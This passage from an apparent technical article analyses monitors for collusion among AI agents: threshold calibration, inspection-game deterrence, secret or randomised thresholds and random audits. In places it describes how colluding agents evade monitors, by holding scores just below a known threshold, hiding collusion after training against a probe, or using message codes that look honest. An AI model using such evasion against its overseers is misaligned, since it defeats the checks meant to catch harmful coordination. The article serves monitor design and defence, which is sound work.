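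In this model, resetting the threshold recovers all the lost recall because honest agents' scores fall as much as colluders' do. If only the colluders knew about the monitor and only their scores fell by one standard deviation, recall would still drop to 55%, but AUROC would fall to 0.96 and the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. Resetting the threshold on honest episodes would then recover none of the lost recall. An operator that announces its monitor should therefore give honest agents the same warning before recalibrating.

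Hiding from a probe may also make collusion less successful. Mohsin and Rahman's probe looks for a pattern in agents' activations. When they erased that pattern while colluders were writing, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random pattern made no such difference. The monitor still flagged every edited episode when it read them again. This is only weak evidence about evasion, since the researchers made the change and the agents didn't learn it themselves.

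Yohan Mathew and colleagues found in 2024 that training agents against a monitor can teach them to hide their collusion instead of stopping it. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman still listed agents trained to beat a collusion probe as a problem for future work.

### When colluders choose the base rate

Installing a monitor may itself make collusion rarer, but a better test for a disease doesn't change how common the disease is. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) study this kind of situation in *Inspection games in arms control*, where an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a treaty it may gain from breaking. The best inspection scheme ideally makes that party comply. Avenhaus (2004) also puts deterrence first in *Applications of Inspection Games*. If deterrence fails, the inspector wants to detect the violation as reliably and as early as possible.

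In the earlier trading example, honest agents earn 10, colluders earn 14, and the operator docks 8 from any agent it catches. With a probability c of getting caught, collusion earns 14 − 8c on average. That is less than 10 if c is above 50%. More generally, c has to exceed the gain from collusion divided by the penalty. If the penalty were 5, the operator would have to catch 80% of collusion, and if it were below 4, no monitor could deter anyone. (An alarm counts toward c only if a reviewer confirms it and the operator acts on it.)

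Suppose 10 groups a day would collude if they faced no risk of being caught. Eight of them stop if the monitor's recall is above 50%, and the other two collude regardless. The table shows the results at the four thresholds used earlier, for 100,000 episodes a day, counting one miss as equal to 1,000 false alarms.

| Threshold | Recall | Colluding episodes | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Cost |
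|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | 30% | 10 | 7 | 10 | 23% | 7,010 |
| High | 60% | 2 | 0.8 | 100 | 1.2% | **900** |
| Medium | 90% | 2 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 1,200 |
| Low | 95% | 2 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.04% | 5,100 |

The very high threshold has by far the best precision but also the highest cost. Deterrence lowers the high threshold's precision from 5.7% to 1.2%, because eight of the ten groups that could have produced true alarms no longer collude. The medium threshold had the lowest cost when the base rate was fixed, but now the high threshold does, because so little collusion remains that catching more of it isn't worth another 900 false alarms.

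If a monitor deterred all collusion, every alarm would be false. An operator that judged the monitor by its precision might then switch it off, and the collusion would return. A monitor that can't detect any collusion could produce the same record of false alarms. Planting known episodes of collusion helps tell these cases apart, at least for the kinds of collusion the operator knows how to stage.

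### A better monitor may not have better precision

The theory of inspection games also covers the choice of threshold. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) models inspection as a game that extends an ordinary statistical test. Suppose that all potential colluders have the payoffs from the trading example, and that neither they nor the operator can commit to a strategy in advance. If recall is above 50%, nobody colludes, so the operator has reason to raise the threshold and do fewer reviews. But once recall falls below 50%, everyone colludes, and the operator has reason to lower the threshold again. In equilibrium, recall is exactly 50% and collusion is just common enough to make that threshold the operator's best choice.

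The slope rule gives the base rate at that point. The next table assumes normally distributed scores and again treats a miss as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

| Distance between honest and colluding scores, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate | Base rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.35% |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 1 in 457,000 | 0.47% |
| 4.5 | 0.0003% | 1 in 25 million | 0.59% |

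Collusion is about a thousand times rarer under the best of these monitors than under the worst, yet precision is hardly better. Under the slope rule, a case that scores exactly at the threshold has about a 0.1% chance of being collusion, however good the monitor is. A better monitor leaves less collusion to find, so precision stays low.

We don't yet know whether AI agents respond to such incentives. The people or firms behind them may, and so may agents trained on rewards that include the penalty. But an agent that has picked up a hidden instruction might collude regardless of the chance of getting caught, and an attacker might want to cause as much harm as possible before anyone reacts.

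*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) compares precision, expected cost and other measures in a single framework, which it extends to attackers who adapt. It also introduces a curve that plots recall against precision for an assumed base rate. Drawing the curve for several base rates shows how much a monitor's apparent quality depends on the assumed rate.

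An operator facing an attacker who chooses the base rate can plan for the worst case. At all four thresholds in the table above, the combined harm from misses and false alarms rises with the base rate, so the worst case is the highest rate the attacker can reach. If that rate is 1 in 100 and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should use the low threshold and accept about 5,000 false alarms a day. This caution makes sense against attackers with nothing to lose, but it wastes most of the reviewers' time against firms that would pay a penalty.

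### Secret thresholds and random audits

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for colluders to stay just below it. Ghanem assumes that colluders know how the monitor works but haven't seen the episodes used to calibrate it, since they can study a published method but not the operator's private data. Keeping the whole monitor secret would be harder and would remove the deterrent effect. Colluders may still infer a secret threshold from which episodes the operator stopped and which it let through.

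An operator can also pick the threshold at random for each episode, for example using the high threshold half the time and the medium one otherwise. Against colluders who don't adapt, recall is then 75% and the false-alarm rate is 0.55%, the averages for the two thresholds. A fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate would usually do at least as well. Randomising helps against colluders who can hold their scores just below a known high threshold. Recall against them is zero if that threshold is fixed, but 50% if the medium one applies half the time. To be sure of avoiding detection, they would have to stay below the medium threshold in every episode.

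Random audits are harder to evade, because colluders can't reduce their chance of selection by changing their scores. If reviewers read 1,000 of 100,000 episodes a day, each episode has a 1% chance of being audited. In the trading example, that would deter a single act of collusion only if the penalty were above 400. Audits deter repeated collusion much more effectively. Two sellers who collude once a day for a year have a 97% chance of being audited at least once, so even a modest penalty can be enough if it covers the whole year's gains.

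Reading alone won't reveal a code that makes messages look perfectly honest, so the auditor should also replay messages from some of the selected episodes to an outsider, or check whether prices follow the messages. When the number of reviews is fixed, each audit uses a review that could have gone to a high-scoring alarm, which is more likely to be true. Most reviews should therefore still go to alarms, with a smaller share reserved for audits that look for colluders who have learned to keep their scores low.
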